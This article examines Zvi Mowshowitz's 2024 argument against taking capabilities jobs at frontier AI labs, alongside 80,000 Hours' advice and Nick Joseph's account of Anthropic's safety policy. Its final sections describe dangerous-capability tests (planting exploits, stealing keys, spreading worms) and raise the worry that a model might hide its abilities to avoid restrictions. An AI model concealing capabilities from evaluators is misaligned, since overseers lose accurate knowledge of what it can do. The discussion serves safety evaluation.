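# Zvi Mowshowitz's 2024 critique of the case for joining frontier AI labs

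## The case for joining a lab and the rule Mowshowitz proposed

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2024. Some people who believe that such models could lead to catastrophe, including human extinction, work at these labs or are considering it, and people concerned with AI risk disagree sharply over whether they should. In 2024 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that anyone with this fear should stay out of the jobs that make the leading models more powerful, whatever skills or influence they hoped to gain there.

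Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that consists largely of long weekly reviews of AI news. His past work includes professional trading, game design and a startup, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, and in Complex Systems' *Bet on it* he described himself as a "rogue journalist about AI". He set out his position on lab jobs in *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*, an April 2024 podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. Mowshowitz was attacking the nonprofit's advice on lab jobs, and the host, Rob Wiblin, spent over half an hour putting the case for joining to him.

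The dispute depends on the distinction between safety roles, which mainly make AI systems safer or better understood, and capabilities roles, which mainly make a lab's next leading model more powerful. In practice the two overlap. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, began as a way to control models but arguably sped up the whole field by making them more useful.

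### Four arguments for joining

Four arguments appear both in Wiblin's questions and in 80,000 Hours' guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, since revised).

1. Career capital. This means the skills, contacts, money and reputation that a person gains in one job and can use to do more good later. Wiblin doubted that anyone could learn frontier AI faster than at a lab that builds it. He added a point about proportions: far more people and money go into capabilities than into safety, so one extra person adds a smaller fraction to capabilities now than the same person would add to safety after switching. A contributor to 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, a collection of expert opinions, put a number on this. Around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher enlarges that group by 1/6,000. (The teams that build frontier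 models are much smaller than that, which Mowshowitz would make a good deal of.)

2. Influence from inside. Employees who take the danger seriously can argue with colleagues, complain, blow the whistle or resign. If all of them refuse to join, Wiblin said, the labs will select for people who do not worry. His evidence that staff matter was the crisis of autumn 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees' threats to leave helped to reverse the decision. That does show that staff can move a lab, though on that occasion they moved it against the board that was supposed to hold it to its mission.

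3. Helping the most careful lab to lead. A responsible company at the front of the field could set standards that rivals copy, use its early models for safety research, give credible warnings and lobby governments for sensible rules. 80,000 Hours points to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of 2023, which ties the development and release of stronger models to tests and safeguards; OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced comparable documents within about a year. A lab can do most of this only if it stays near the front, so someone who trusts the lab could help by doing almost any job there well.

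4. Safety research where the best models are. Researchers inside a lab have stronger models, more computing power, more information and often better collaborators than researchers outside. Some of the work hardly exists elsewhere, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) from theft. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave a newer version of this argument in an interview with Wiblin: his team now has less trouble finding the ideal approach than getting obviously useful measures adopted inside a complicated organisation.

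The fourth argument supports taking safety roles only. The other three, if sound, also support taking capabilities roles, and almost all of the disagreement is about capabilities roles.

### The 80,000 Hours guidance

80,000 Hours published the guide in June 2023 and concluded that "it's complicated". Its staff had asked 22 people they considered well informed, and knew to hold a range of views, whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should be open to roles that advance capabilities. Eleven answered, anonymously. One told people early in their careers that if they could get into a lab and liked the work they "should probably go for it", because what a junior employee learns probably does more good than their work does harm. Another, who expected uncontrolled AI to destroy humanity, offered the rule of thumb "don't advance capabilities", or failing that, do it in private. A third thought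 the label "capabilities" was a poor guide to whether a project was good or bad, yet still advised against work on the main bottlenecks to general AI "even if there is a learning or career upside", unless it had a clear safety benefit or careful mitigation. This is close to what Mowshowitz would later say. Because 80,000 Hours picked the panel for its variety and half of it did not reply, the range of disagreement in the answers can't be used to estimate how common each view is.

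80,000 Hours has since revised the guide. In the original text, it judged that broadly advancing capabilities was "probably harmful", but guessed that many such roles, especially junior ones, would do no harm and that it was sometimes right to recommend potentially harmful ones. It named no preferred lab. The guide's opening summary was almost unchanged in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, the version online in May 2024, so Mowshowitz was responding to roughly this advice. 80,000 Hours decided to rewrite the guide that same month. When 80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler (2024) posted the new version on 30 August, they said that events since the first edition had made them more concerned about working for these companies.

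80,000 Hours drew on three surveys for the 2024 guide instead of two. Its verdict was still "it's complicated", but its advice was stricter. In 2023 it had told readers to avoid "certain positions", such as making the training of very large models more efficient, unless they felt "awesome" about the lab as a force for good. In 2024 it applied that test to the vast majority of lab jobs, from model research to sales and human resources, arguing that their main effect is to help the company and speed up progress. It also dropped the second argument for joining, the chance to shape a lab's approach to governance, from its list of advantages, and wrote that a wish to influence culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a role. It kept career capital on the list, with a longer warning about money and social pressure.

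The copy online in September 2026 differs from the 2024 text only in small edits. It still identifies the leading companies "as of summer 2024", so that information may be out of date. Its reading list now includes an essay by Joe Carlsmith on leaving Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, for Anthropic. Coefficient Giving is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and its cofounder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Both facts are relevant to 80,000 Hours' advice on Anthropic, and it discloses them in a footnote.

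### Mowshowitz's rule

Mowshowitz told Wiblin that he felt "very, very strongly" that the guidance was wrong. What he proposed in its place depends on the job.

Mowshowitz considers safety roles acceptable at any lab that the applicant has evaluated and found to be doing "legitimate safety work", provided that the work "will not effectively end up as capabilities work". Elsewhere in the interview, he added that the lab must be willing to let the person do actual alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and that the job should be the person's best opportunity to do it.

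Mowshowitz said a job at Anthropic is something "one can reasonably consider" under certain conditions. Applicants must think for themselves, talk to people there and learn things that outsiders do not know. Once hired, they must speak up for what they think is right and be "willing to walk out the door immediately" if the company asks them to do something that is "not actually good". This is a stricter standard than refusing to do harm. He did not say which jobs at Anthropic he meant. He had already allowed safety roles at any suitable lab, so the exception for Anthropic presumably covers other roles too. Yet later in the conversation he listed Anthropic with OpenAI and DeepMind among the labs he thinks are doing something bad by advancing the frontier.

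Mowshowitz called it "indefensible and insane" for anyone who shares his view of the danger to take a capabilities role at OpenAI or DeepMind for career capital, or to improve the lab's attitude to safety. He was referring to the hundreds of people, perhaps the low thousands, who directly push the frontier forward. He did not call them bad people, since they presumably see the world differently. He also did not object in the same way to AI jobs in general. Many companies build things with AI without advancing the leading models, and he described it as "a very, very small ask" that people get their career capital there.

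His condition on safety work is more demanding than it looks, and he used OpenAI's Superalignment team to explain it. Jan Leike and his colleagues wanted to take an AI system just capable enough to do alignment research and learn how to direct it to that research. But a system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research at least as well. Leike had conceded to Wiblin the year before that the arrival of such a system would be a precarious moment. He expected it to come regardless, and he planned to push for using as much of the system as possible for alignment.

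Mowshowitz replied that the team's project was good "if and only if you will make a good decision" about how to use the result. He reasoned that if nobody could direct such a system usefully, a lab would hopefully not be foolish enough to set it loose. Once Leike's team had solved that problem, the company could direct the system to make itself more powerful, and commercial pressure would push the company to do so. The research could therefore succeed and still leave the world worse off if the team got too small a share of the resources, if alignment took longer than capabilities, or if alignment had no good solution. Even a full solution, meaning AI that does what its user instructs, would not settle what happens when many competing people and companies instruct such systems. So someone considering a safety role has to judge the lab's leadership as well as the research.

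The part about resources was soon tested. In spring 2024 several senior members of the Superalignment team left OpenAI, citing a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, the company had reportedly not given the team access to the 20 per cent of its computing power that it had publicly promised, and it dissolved the team after the resignations. Discussing the departures in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, Mowshowitz summarised Leike's complaint as years of "shiny new products" taking priority over safety culture. Mowshowitz's deeper worry, that a successful Superalignment team would give OpenAI a tool for racing ahead, went untested because the team did not last long enough.

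### How strict the rule is

Wiblin placed Mowshowitz at one end of the range of opinion. He knew other people, whose advice he usually found sound, who thought it insane *not* to take almost any role at a lab. Mowshowitz answered that he was a moderate. Some people, he said, held that nobody should have anything to do with these labs for any reason, and some would extend that to building AI products at all. He had heard such positions from reasonable people within the previous week and thought them "highly reasonable". He described the opposite extreme as going wherever the action is and hoping that one's presence helps. Between these extremes, "moderate" is a fair label, since he accepts the fourth argument for joining and does not rule out working at Anthropic. However, he sees almost no case for taking capabilities roles at OpenAI and DeepMind.

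Mowshowitz said several times that the rule applies only to people who believe that faster progress at the frontier makes catastrophe more likely. Some people who fear AI do not believe this. Wiblin said that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, would welcome a general slowdown but doubts that slowing one lab a little achieves much. When Wiblin asked for the best opposing case, Mowshowitz said that a large lead for one lab or a small group could make a race less dangerous. He also gave some weight to the idea of an overhang, meaning that if researchers hold back while computing power keeps growing, progress may later come in a sudden jump, with less time to adapt. A person could also think that the timing of very powerful AI does not affect whether it is safe. Mowshowitz disagreed, but he did not call such a person inconsistent for taking a capabilities job.

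80,000 Hours' 2023 guide stated a preference, all else equal, for slower progress on capabilities. The 2024 version calls it "pretty reasonable", as a rule of thumb, to avoid work whose primary effect is to speed up the arrival of transformative AI. The two sides therefore mostly agree that a typical capabilities role does some harm, but they differ over whether later benefits can make up for that harm. 80,000 Hours is wary of that reasoning but does not rule it out, while Mowshowitz comes close to ruling it out.

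He applied the rule leniently in his newsletter. In AI #80, his weekly post of early September 2024, he shared a Google DeepMind vacancy in frontier model safety without endorsing it, telling readers, "as always", to "use your own judgment on whether this is helpful or ethical". He may have since become more favorable to working at Anthropic. The show notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, from autumn 2025, describe working there as a "net good idea", though an AI tool wrote those notes and they may oversimplify what he said.

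Nick Joseph, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of training, defended the case for joining a lab in *Nick Joseph on whether Anthropic's AI safety policy is up to the task* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an 80,000 Hours interview recorded on 30 May 2024 and published on 22 August. Joseph managed more than 40 people who train Claude models. This was clearly a capabilities role, and it was at the one lab for which Mowshowitz had made an exception.

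## Why he opposes capabilities jobs

Mowshowitz opposes capabilities jobs for four reasons. He argues that faster progress at the frontier makes catastrophe more likely, that one extra person at a leading lab noticeably speeds up that progress, that the hope of doing good later does not justify serious harm now, and that people can learn the same skills somewhere less dangerous. He did not present these claims as a formal argument in the 80,000 Hours interview, but Wiblin pressed him on each of them. Anyone who rejects the claim about faster progress has no reason to accept his conclusion, as he says himself, but someone who doubts that other employers teach as much could still think the job wrong.

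### Does faster progress raise the risk?

Some people who fear AI think that speeding up the leading models does little harm, and a few think it helps. Their most developed argument, known as the overhang, is that computing power grows at its own pace whatever the labs do, and in the end determines what AI can do. Suppose the hardware available to a lab doubles every year and researchers hold back their software for three years. When they resume, they have eight times as much hardware to run it on, and capabilities jump instead of rising gradually. The argument concludes that it is safer to keep software close to what the hardware allows. Wiblin found this "slightly too cute by half", since it amounts to speeding up now to slow down later, but he thought its proponents were sincere.

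Mowshowitz gave the overhang argument some weight but disputed its assumptions. He doubted that software always advances as far as the hardware allows. As he understands machine learning, progress depends on detailed expertise that builds up as people invest in it, so a field that had held back could not catch up all at once. He also doubted that hardware grows independently of AI progress, because better models make chips more valuable, which draws money into producing more of them and inventing better ones. A lab that races ahead to use up the overhang therefore helps to create the next one. This is his best reply, because the case for racing fails if racing increases the stock of chips.

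Mowshowitz's argument from consistency was less convincing. He said that people who believed only hardware mattered would be trying to slow it down, and he saw a "missing mood" there. "Why are you working at OpenAI?" he asked. Wiblin liked the point but answered that the chip industry is enormous and extends far beyond AI, so one person can hardly affect it. Wiblin's answer holds up because, if software work at a lab really makes no difference to the danger, doing it for the skills does no harm, and people who do it aren't hypocrites for leaving the chip industry alone.

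Hardware did matter in Mowshowitz's own account of 2024. In *AI #78*, a newsletter post from that August, he discussed AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's theory that Nvidia had in effect imposed a pause by rationing its chips, leaving no company with enough to train a next-generation model. Mowshowitz wrote that this "would explain a lot", though he still found it odd that so many labs had models of similar strength. If chips were the limit, one more researcher could have brought the next generation forward only slightly. But he also suggested that only OpenAI and perhaps Anthropic might have the skill to train such a model, which would mean that skilled people were scarce too. Slower work on software would then still delay the next generation somewhat, though less than if software were the only limit.

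Another objection is that safety researchers need strong models to study. Wiblin noted that alignment research was moving much faster than five years earlier, partly because researchers could now see what dangerous systems might look like. Mowshowitz answered with the meme of a sweating man choosing between two red buttons, saying that nobody can claim both that researchers can't make progress until capabilities improve and that they are already making good progress.

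Alignment research may have been slow with the models of 2019 and faster with those of 2024, and it may be faster still with later ones. But this does not show that the later models should come sooner. What counts is how much work researchers get done between the first models good enough to study and the first ones able to cause a catastrophe. If the models of 2024 were already good enough to study, slower capabilities progress after that would have lengthened this period.

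Mowshowitz had less to say about Paul Christiano's doubt that slowing one lab a little changes much. Asked for the best argument on that side, he gave one and did not rebut it. Joseph, who worked at Anthropic, expressed a similar doubt in his 80,000 Hours interview. Wiblin asked him whether a Claude model that rivals or beats the competition pushes other companies to release faster and test less. Joseph said that there was definitely an effect, but that commercial pressure had been heavy since ChatGPT anyway, and that he did not know how much Anthropic added. The claim that faster progress raises the risk is plausible, and 80,000 Hours broadly accepts it, but nobody in these conversations estimated how much risk one lab's extra speed adds.

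### How much does one recruit add?

People often defend taking harmful jobs by appealing to replaceability, the degree to which someone equally good would do the job if they declined it. If a lab has a fixed number of posts and plenty of good candidates, a recruit's effect is only the difference between their work and the next candidate's, which is small.

Mowshowitz thinks the labs are "hiring above a threshold" and competing for everyone good enough to employ. A recruit who meets the threshold doesn't take anyone else's place, so the lab gains all of that person's work. He admitted that the labs could not absorb tens of thousands of qualified people if that many turned up. His claim is thus about the supply of talent in 2024, and it could stop being true.

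Wiblin also argued that one person adds proportionally less to capabilities than to safety, a defence that does not depend on the recruit displacing anyone. Mowshowitz objected to the way Wiblin counted. He said the capabilities count should include only the people working on GPT-5 and similar models, who were a fraction of OpenAI's staff, then fewer than 1,000 across all departments. He saw OpenAI's alignment researchers as part of a larger pool that cooperates across organisations, while its capabilities team was more or less alone at the front of the race.

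The figures below are invented to illustrate the dispute. They are not estimates of real staff numbers.

| Way of counting | Capabilities staff | One recruit adds | Safety staff | One recruit adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 1% |
| Only the team on the next model | 200 | 0.5% | 100 | 1% |
| Only safety researchers pooled | 1,000 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.2% |
| Mowshowitz's, with both changes | 200 | 0.5% | 500 | 0.2% |

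Wiblin's count makes a person ten times as significant in safety as in capabilities, while Mowshowitz's makes them two and a half times as significant in capabilities. With these numbers, Mowshowitz needs both of his changes to reverse the result, since either one alone leaves a person twice as significant in safety. The second change is open to challenge because ideas and staff also move between capabilities teams. If three teams of 200 count as one pool, a recruit adds nearly equal amounts to each side, about 0.17% to capabilities and 0.2% to safety. The percentages also don't show whether a 1% larger safety effort offsets the harm of a 1% larger capabilities effort, which matters at least as much as the head counts.

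Wiblin tested the reasoning by asking whether the world would be better off if OpenAI's GPT-5 team and its Superalignment team each hired one more equally able person. Mowshowitz thought there was no obvious answer. He guessed that it was a bad trade "at current margins", but said he had not thought about it particularly. Wiblin suspected that it was a good one. Since both men were guessing on the question where the numbers matter most, Mowshowitz's certainty about capabilities jobs must come from somewhere else.

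Part of his objection concerns delay. Hiring someone for capabilities who plans to switch to safety later is worse than making two simultaneous hires. The safety team may not want them or have room to grow, their views may have changed, and each additional safety researcher matters less as the field expands. But time can also help the recruit make up for the earlier work. In the last row of the table, suppose the safety pool has doubled to 1,000 by the time they switch, so they add 0.1%. Offsetting three years of capabilities work at 0.5% would then take fifteen years of safety work, or fewer if they have become more skilled. Whether anyone has fifteen years depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives, so people who expect it soon have the least reason to rely on offsetting their capabilities work later.

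### The evidence on hiring limits

Joseph provided some evidence that talent was scarce. Asked in May 2024 what held back better models, he told 80,000 Hours that "people and time are probably the main bottlenecks" at Anthropic, which had significant amounts of computing power and data. He thought better algorithms were mostly a matter of having people to work on them, but admitted this might be "the manager in me". One recruit could also make a difference to his team of just over 40, enlarging it by more than 2%. This fits Mowshowitz's picture well, but it is one manager's impression of one lab. A shortage of people could also mean either too few good applicants, which would imply that the lab hires everyone who meets its standard, or too little capacity to train and manage them, which would not.

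The other bottleneck, time, counts against Mowshowitz's argument. Joseph explained that some research has to happen in sequence. A team tries an idea with few resources, waits for the result, builds an understanding, then designs the next experiment, and extra staff can't do much to shorten this process. He also said that improvements had become harder to find once the easy ones had been found, but the number of researchers had grown, so the overall pace had stayed about the same. If so, making a team 2% larger speeds up its progress by less than 2%.

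Head counts are harder to interpret once AI writes most of a lab's code, as Anthropic reported in autumn 2026. The effect on Mowshowitz's argument depends on what limits the number of AI workers. If each new employee brings a full share of AI labour, a recruit still adds 0.5% to the output of a team of 200, but that 0.5% is now far more work. If the number of AI workers depends on the lab's computing power instead, the recruit only helps to direct a workforce that would exist anyway. If those AI workers produce half the team's output, the recruit adds 0.25%. Safety teams can use the same tools, so the balance between capabilities and safety jobs need not change. Labs also seem less likely to hire everyone who meets a threshold of competence if their own models can do routine engineering. Researchers with unusually good judgement may be as scarce as ever, and they are the people 80,000 Hours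 would most like to see in safety roles.

### Harm now, good later

Mowshowitz's firmest objection is moral and does not depend on these sums. He said that doing active harm in the hope of helping later is "just not how morality works", and that nobody should work for the tobacco company Philip Morris to get into a position to do good. He asked listeners whether they would take a job working on something as bad as they believe frontier AI to be if its effects on living people were visible and immediate.

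Wiblin restated this as a strict ban on jobs that are immoral in themselves. Mowshowitz drew back slightly, saying that a rule against ever taking a job that does any harm seemed "very harsh". His point was about scale. If "let's say 2,000 people" are the ones mainly working to destroy the world, he wanted people to get their career capital anywhere but in that group. The figure is illustrative, but a group that small concentrates the blame. If its work added, hypothetically, ten percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, each member's equal share would be one chance in 20,000, or 400,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. Someone who believes anything like this has reason to find Philip Morris a mild comparison. But the same arithmetic would make a good safety researcher enormously valuable, so scale alone doesn't determine whether the exchange is acceptable.

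His private jet example shows where he draws the line. He thought an executive who flies by private jet and buys carbon offsets has a defensible position, but one who does so in order to get rich and campaign for the climate afterwards does not. The first compensates for the harm at the time, while the second relies on a future self who may never do so. Mowshowitz therefore accepts some offsetting, provided that it is prompt and reliable. This also explains why he treated the two simultaneous hires as an open question and the plan to switch later as a plain mistake. Much of what he presents as a moral rule is doubt that people will make up for the harm later.

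Mowshowitz also distrusted the arguments for joining because they recommend the job that would make a person most prosperous and excite them most, but that also looks like the worst thing they could do. He did not claim that the arguments were worthless, since a recruit might end up as chief executive of OpenAI, but he thought people should be "deeply suspicious" of reasoning so convenient to the person doing it. "What doesn't that allow?" he asked. Wiblin agreed in general that people who are allowed to offset present harm with future good will rationalise all kinds of terrible things.

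Wiblin then offered a counterexample. He had heard of animal advocates who took ordinary jobs in factory farming to learn how people in the industry think, what they fear and which arguments appeal to them, rather than to film in secret. They then moved to advocacy organisations and used the knowledge there. He did not know whether this was a good idea, but he could not dismiss it.

Mowshowitz was appalled. He does not share the advocates' view of farming, but he said that if he did, taking such a job would mean working in a torture factory and making the torture more profitable in order to understand the torturers. He could accept going undercover to photograph what happens, but could not imagine helping to make it more profitable. He then conceded that "maybe instrumentally that might even be the play" in some situations, for someone confident of sticking to the plan. Wiblin said he would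 find such a person amazing and be unsure whether they were crazy or brilliant.

That concession is important because it allows the strategy for people who can trust themselves. But the example gives little support for taking capabilities jobs. Wiblin had only heard of these advocates, and he offered no evidence that their years in the industry made them more effective. An ordinary employee is also a tiny part of a vast industry, whereas a frontier researcher is, on Mowshowitz's account, one of a couple of thousand. Finally, the advocates gained knowledge of the people they meant to oppose, which a safety researcher needs less than technical skill.

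Mowshowitz also used the factory farm comparison to argue against trying to change a lab's culture from inside. He said no animal advocate would join a factory farm to argue for slightly bigger cages. Wiblin thought the cases differed because nobody really knows how dangerous AI is, so people at a lab may change their minds as evidence comes in, while views about eating meat are more fixed. Mowshowitz conceded only that this made the plan "marginally less crazy". Wiblin's argument is stronger here, because people who are uncertain are easier for a colleague to persuade. Mowshowitz later quoted Amanda Askell of Anthropic, who called joining a company you think is bad, to be a force for good inside it, the career equivalent of "I can change him". He added no comment, but he had described that part of the post as covering "when not to get involved". Askell's remark applies only to people who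 think the company is bad, and an Anthropic employee presumably doesn't think that about Anthropic.

### Can people learn the same things elsewhere?

Wiblin had assumed that anyone who avoided the leading labs would lose a lot of career capital. When he asked for competitive alternatives, Mowshowitz named no employers but said that "almost any other place" building something with AI offers plenty of experience while contributing "orders of magnitude less" to the danger. He had already conceded that people learn more, and faster, at the leading labs. His position is therefore that avoiding them is worth the lost learning, which is easier to defend than a claim that nothing is lost.

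He also questioned career capital itself. Much of it is reputation, which he expects to matter less in AI, where people with real skill and understanding can build things, release them and get noticed. He gained his own reputation "incidentally", in strange and unexpected ways. He does not want his children to collect a degree, a doctorate and a prestigious employer, a path he thinks is of little use and damages people's minds. In *AI #78* he added that employers rely on credentials because other signs of talent are hard to read, and that AI will make those signs easier to read, so he would put less effort into credentials in future.

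This is fair as a criticism of prestige. It also fits his account of hiring, since if labs take anyone who meets their standard, a skilled outsider should be able to move straight into a safety role without first working on a capabilities team. But career capital includes skills, and here his views are in tension. In the same post, he responded to the economist Tyler Cowen's worry that universities give too little reward to people who improve language models. Mowshowitz wrote that such people had already moved to the frontier labs, where they can achieve much more, and that academia's contribution to frontier capabilities was "remarkably close to zero". If nearly all the frontier work happens inside a few companies, some of the knowledge must be hard to pick up anywhere else. That matters little to someone who wants to study small models or work on policy, but a good deal to someone who wants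 to make the training of very large models safe. His own route, through trading, games and writing, is poor evidence about that last kind of career.

### Joseph's advice on capabilities roles

Joseph did not defend capabilities jobs as just a step towards something better. He advised people considering one to find out the lab's theory of change, meaning how it thinks its work will improve the outcome. He said they should ask the staff how their capabilities work leads somewhere better, and decide whether they agree with the answer. They should also ask the lab's safety team and outside safety researchers the same question, and examine the company's record and governance.

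Much of Joseph's advice matches the conditions that Mowshowitz sets for jobs at Anthropic. It also avoids his objection to doing harm now for the sake of later good, because it tells people to take the job only if they are convinced that the work itself helps. Mowshowitz accepts that such people are not doing wrong by their own standards. The two men then disagree about whether any lab's theory of change is true. Employees are not the most reliable judges of that, since people who found the theory unconvincing are less likely to have joined or stayed. Joseph's suggestion to ask safety researchers outside the company is the best protection against this bias, provided that the applicant is prepared to accept a negative answer.

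## Whether Anthropic and its safety policy are an exception

Anthropic's theory of change, which Joseph tells applicants to ask about, is roughly that powerful AI is coming whatever one company does, so some of the people who worry about it most should be among those leading its development. He gave a version of this argument in his 80,000 Hours interview when he explained why he did not favour an immediate pause. He said that not everyone would stop, so the labs that care most about safety would pause while the others continued. If that is right, a capabilities job at the most careful lab helps to make AI safer, because a lab that falls behind has little influence on the rest.

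Mowshowitz had accepted that a large lead for people who understood the stakes could allow more time for safety work. But the argument requires applicants to know which lab is the most careful, and to expect it to stay that way. Joseph's own career shows how hard that is. When he decided to work on safety, he thought OpenAI had by far the best safety research, and he applied three times before it hired him. His judgement may have been sound when he made it, but it was out of date about eight months after he was hired, when all the leaders of OpenAI's safety team left, most of them to start Anthropic.

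Founders have relied on the same argument. OpenAI began in 2015 partly because its founders did not want to leave powerful AI to Google. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI, and in 2024 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence. When it raised $1 billion, largely from two venture capital firms, Mowshowitz wrote that this was probably some use of the word "safe" that he hadn't met before. Each new lab added a competitor, though a defender could reply that each was more careful than the one its founders had left.

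A careful lab also has to keep up with its rivals. In 2024 Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a checklist of what the company would need to get right, and it started with "not missing the boat on capabilities". Joseph had already granted that a competitive Claude puts some pressure on rivals. That October Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay on the benefits of AI. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain control of the AI supply chain and increasingly isolate everyone else. In *AI #86*, his newsletter post on the essay, Mowshowitz asked how the countries targeted by the plan would respond when they learned of it. He also complained that Amodei didn't explain how AI systems would stay under human control, but assumed that they would. The researcher Andrew Critch defended the essay as a necessary answer to the question of what future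 people are fighting for.

An interview Amodei had given a few weeks earlier bothered Mowshowitz more. The economics writer Noah Smith asked whether AI could leave people destitute in a world of abundance, and Amodei talked about the gains going to the owners of AI companies and about poor countries missing out. Mowshowitz thought the main danger was that AI systems themselves would end up with the resources and the control. He concluded that Amodei either did not understand this or was choosing not to mention it to a friendly interviewer, and he found both possibilities worrying. One podcast answer is weak evidence about how a company will behave, and Anthropic also had a firmer written statement in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

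### How the policy worked in 2024

The RSP sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which Anthropic based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous diseases. In May 2024, Anthropic's best model, Claude 3 Opus, was at ASL-2, the level for models that cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Joseph, who worked under the policy but had not designed it, described the procedure roughly as follows.

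1. Anthropic names "red-line" capabilities, which no model should have until stronger safeguards are in place. One example is enabling a non-expert to make a weapon of mass killing as easily as an expert could.

2. It writes easier "yellow-line" tests, which a model should pass well before it reaches a red line. For biological weapons, these included multiple-choice questions and trials that compared people using Claude with people using a search engine. For autonomy, they included adding an exploit to popular open-source code, stealing a key from a fake copy of Anthropic's own service and spreading a worm to undefended machines. Testers use a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, because a thief could remove that training.

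3. It repeats the tests during training each time "effective compute" has grown fourfold. This measure counts better algorithms as well as extra computing power.

4. If a model crosses a yellow line, Anthropic examines it. Either the test was a poor one, in which case staff go to the board and write a better one, or the ASL-3 safeguards come into force. These include security that can stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the weights. Experts also try as hard as they can to misuse the model in every form that Anthropic plans to release.

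5. If the company cannot secure the model, it stops training. If it can secure the model but cannot prevent dangerous misuse, it keeps the model internal until it can.

Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4. It had promised to do so by the time it trained an ASL-3 model, and to pause if the definition was not ready.

### Joseph's case for it

Joseph liked the policy partly because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to it. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to help build a bioweapon loses nothing by promising to take precautions if it ever can. The policy also delays the most expensive precautions until they are needed, so if dangerous models arrive in ten years instead of two, no one will have spent the extra eight years on unnecessary safeguards.

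His other main argument, about money, was that once a missing safeguard can block a release, the safety teams face the same pressure to deliver as the product teams, and the company judges them on whether the safeguard works, not on how much it spent. He said someone from a safety team asked him nearly every week when ASL-3 would arrive, because their deadline depended on a model's capability rather than a date. About 8 per cent of the staff worked on security. These details suggest that the policy changed how Anthropic planned its work, which is more than a statement of principles usually does.

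The same incentive could also work against safety. A company that must pass a check before a release has a reason to build the safeguard, but also a reason to decide that the safeguard is good enough or that the test was too strict. The policy allowed for the conclusion that the test was too strict, and sometimes that will be correct. Because billions of dollars are at stake, it matters a lot who makes that decision.

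### Who applies the rules

Wiblin asked how useful the policy would be if the people applying it were not very good at testing and did not much believe in the safety project. He pointed out that it used words such as "unlikely" and "substantially", which a company under pressure could interpret in its own favor. Joseph said that his colleagues were talented and committed, but he called the criticism valid and hoped to make the wording more precise over time. He thought that if the company set a precise rule too early and then had to change it, it would lose credibility.

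Joseph did describe some checks on whether Anthropic follows its safety policy. The board had adopted the policy, a team confirmed that colleagues had run the tests properly, and whistleblower protections would let staff report a breach. He said he would refuse an order to train a model in violation of the policy, and that if he passed the order on, his team would refuse too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, elected some directors and would eventually elect most of them. Wiblin was not reassured, because OpenAI's board had also looked powerful on paper, but the staff had sided with the chief executive and that had decided the outcome. Joseph's confidence in his colleagues is thus reasonable only as long as Anthropic keeps hiring people who care about the policy, which gets harder as a company grows.

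Bowman's checklist contained a stricter standard, which he named the LeCun test after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who dismisses fears of catastrophe. A lab should write its safety policy so well that it would still protect people if another lab adopted it and put someone like LeCun in charge of carrying it out. At the very least, the policy should fail very visibly before disaster struck. Mowshowitz loved this idea. He was less enthusiastic about the checklist as a whole, because Bowman told people to do the safety work properly without explaining how, but he thought the world would be in a "vastly better position" if Anthropic carried it out.

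By Joseph's own account, the 2024 RSP would not have protected anyone under such a manager. Its failure might have been somewhat visible, since Anthropic published the policy and reports on its testing. Outsiders could have noticed an open breach, but they could hardly have told whether a tester had tried very hard.

Both men in the interview wanted outside enforcement eventually. Joseph said he would feel more comfortable if external auditors judged the results, but no established auditors had the expertise yet. He saw company policies as a trial run that governments could learn from, and said only regulation could deal with labs that had no such policy.

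SB 1047 was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to publish safety plans. Anthropic had offered to support it if legislators made certain changes. In August 2024 Mowshowitz counted six major requests, of which he said legislators had fully met three and mostly met two. He called on Anthropic to back the bill publicly and said his opinion of the company would rise if it did. If it stayed neutral, he would trust it less than if it had never got involved. If it opposed the bill, he would regard its policy team as untrustworthy and hostile to safety. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but stopped short of endorsing it.

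One of the changes makes Anthropic's record on outside enforcement look weaker. The company had asked legislators to narrow the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and they largely did. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei never addressed why a state would need that power when the harm could be catastrophic. Mowshowitz still supported the amended bill, which he thought was more likely to pass but less beneficial than the original. Anthropic may have had good reasons to fear clumsy officials, but suing after the event is little use against the kind of disaster the RSP is meant to prevent.

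### Whether the tests would catch danger in time

Joseph worried most that testers might fail to draw out what a model can do, when a better researcher or a little more effort might have succeeded. He quoted a saying, "No negative result is final." He also worried about dangers that nobody had thought to test for, or that would turn up earlier than expected. Wiblin added that a capable model might hide its abilities to avoid restrictions. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this first and get caught, but admitted this was not certain.

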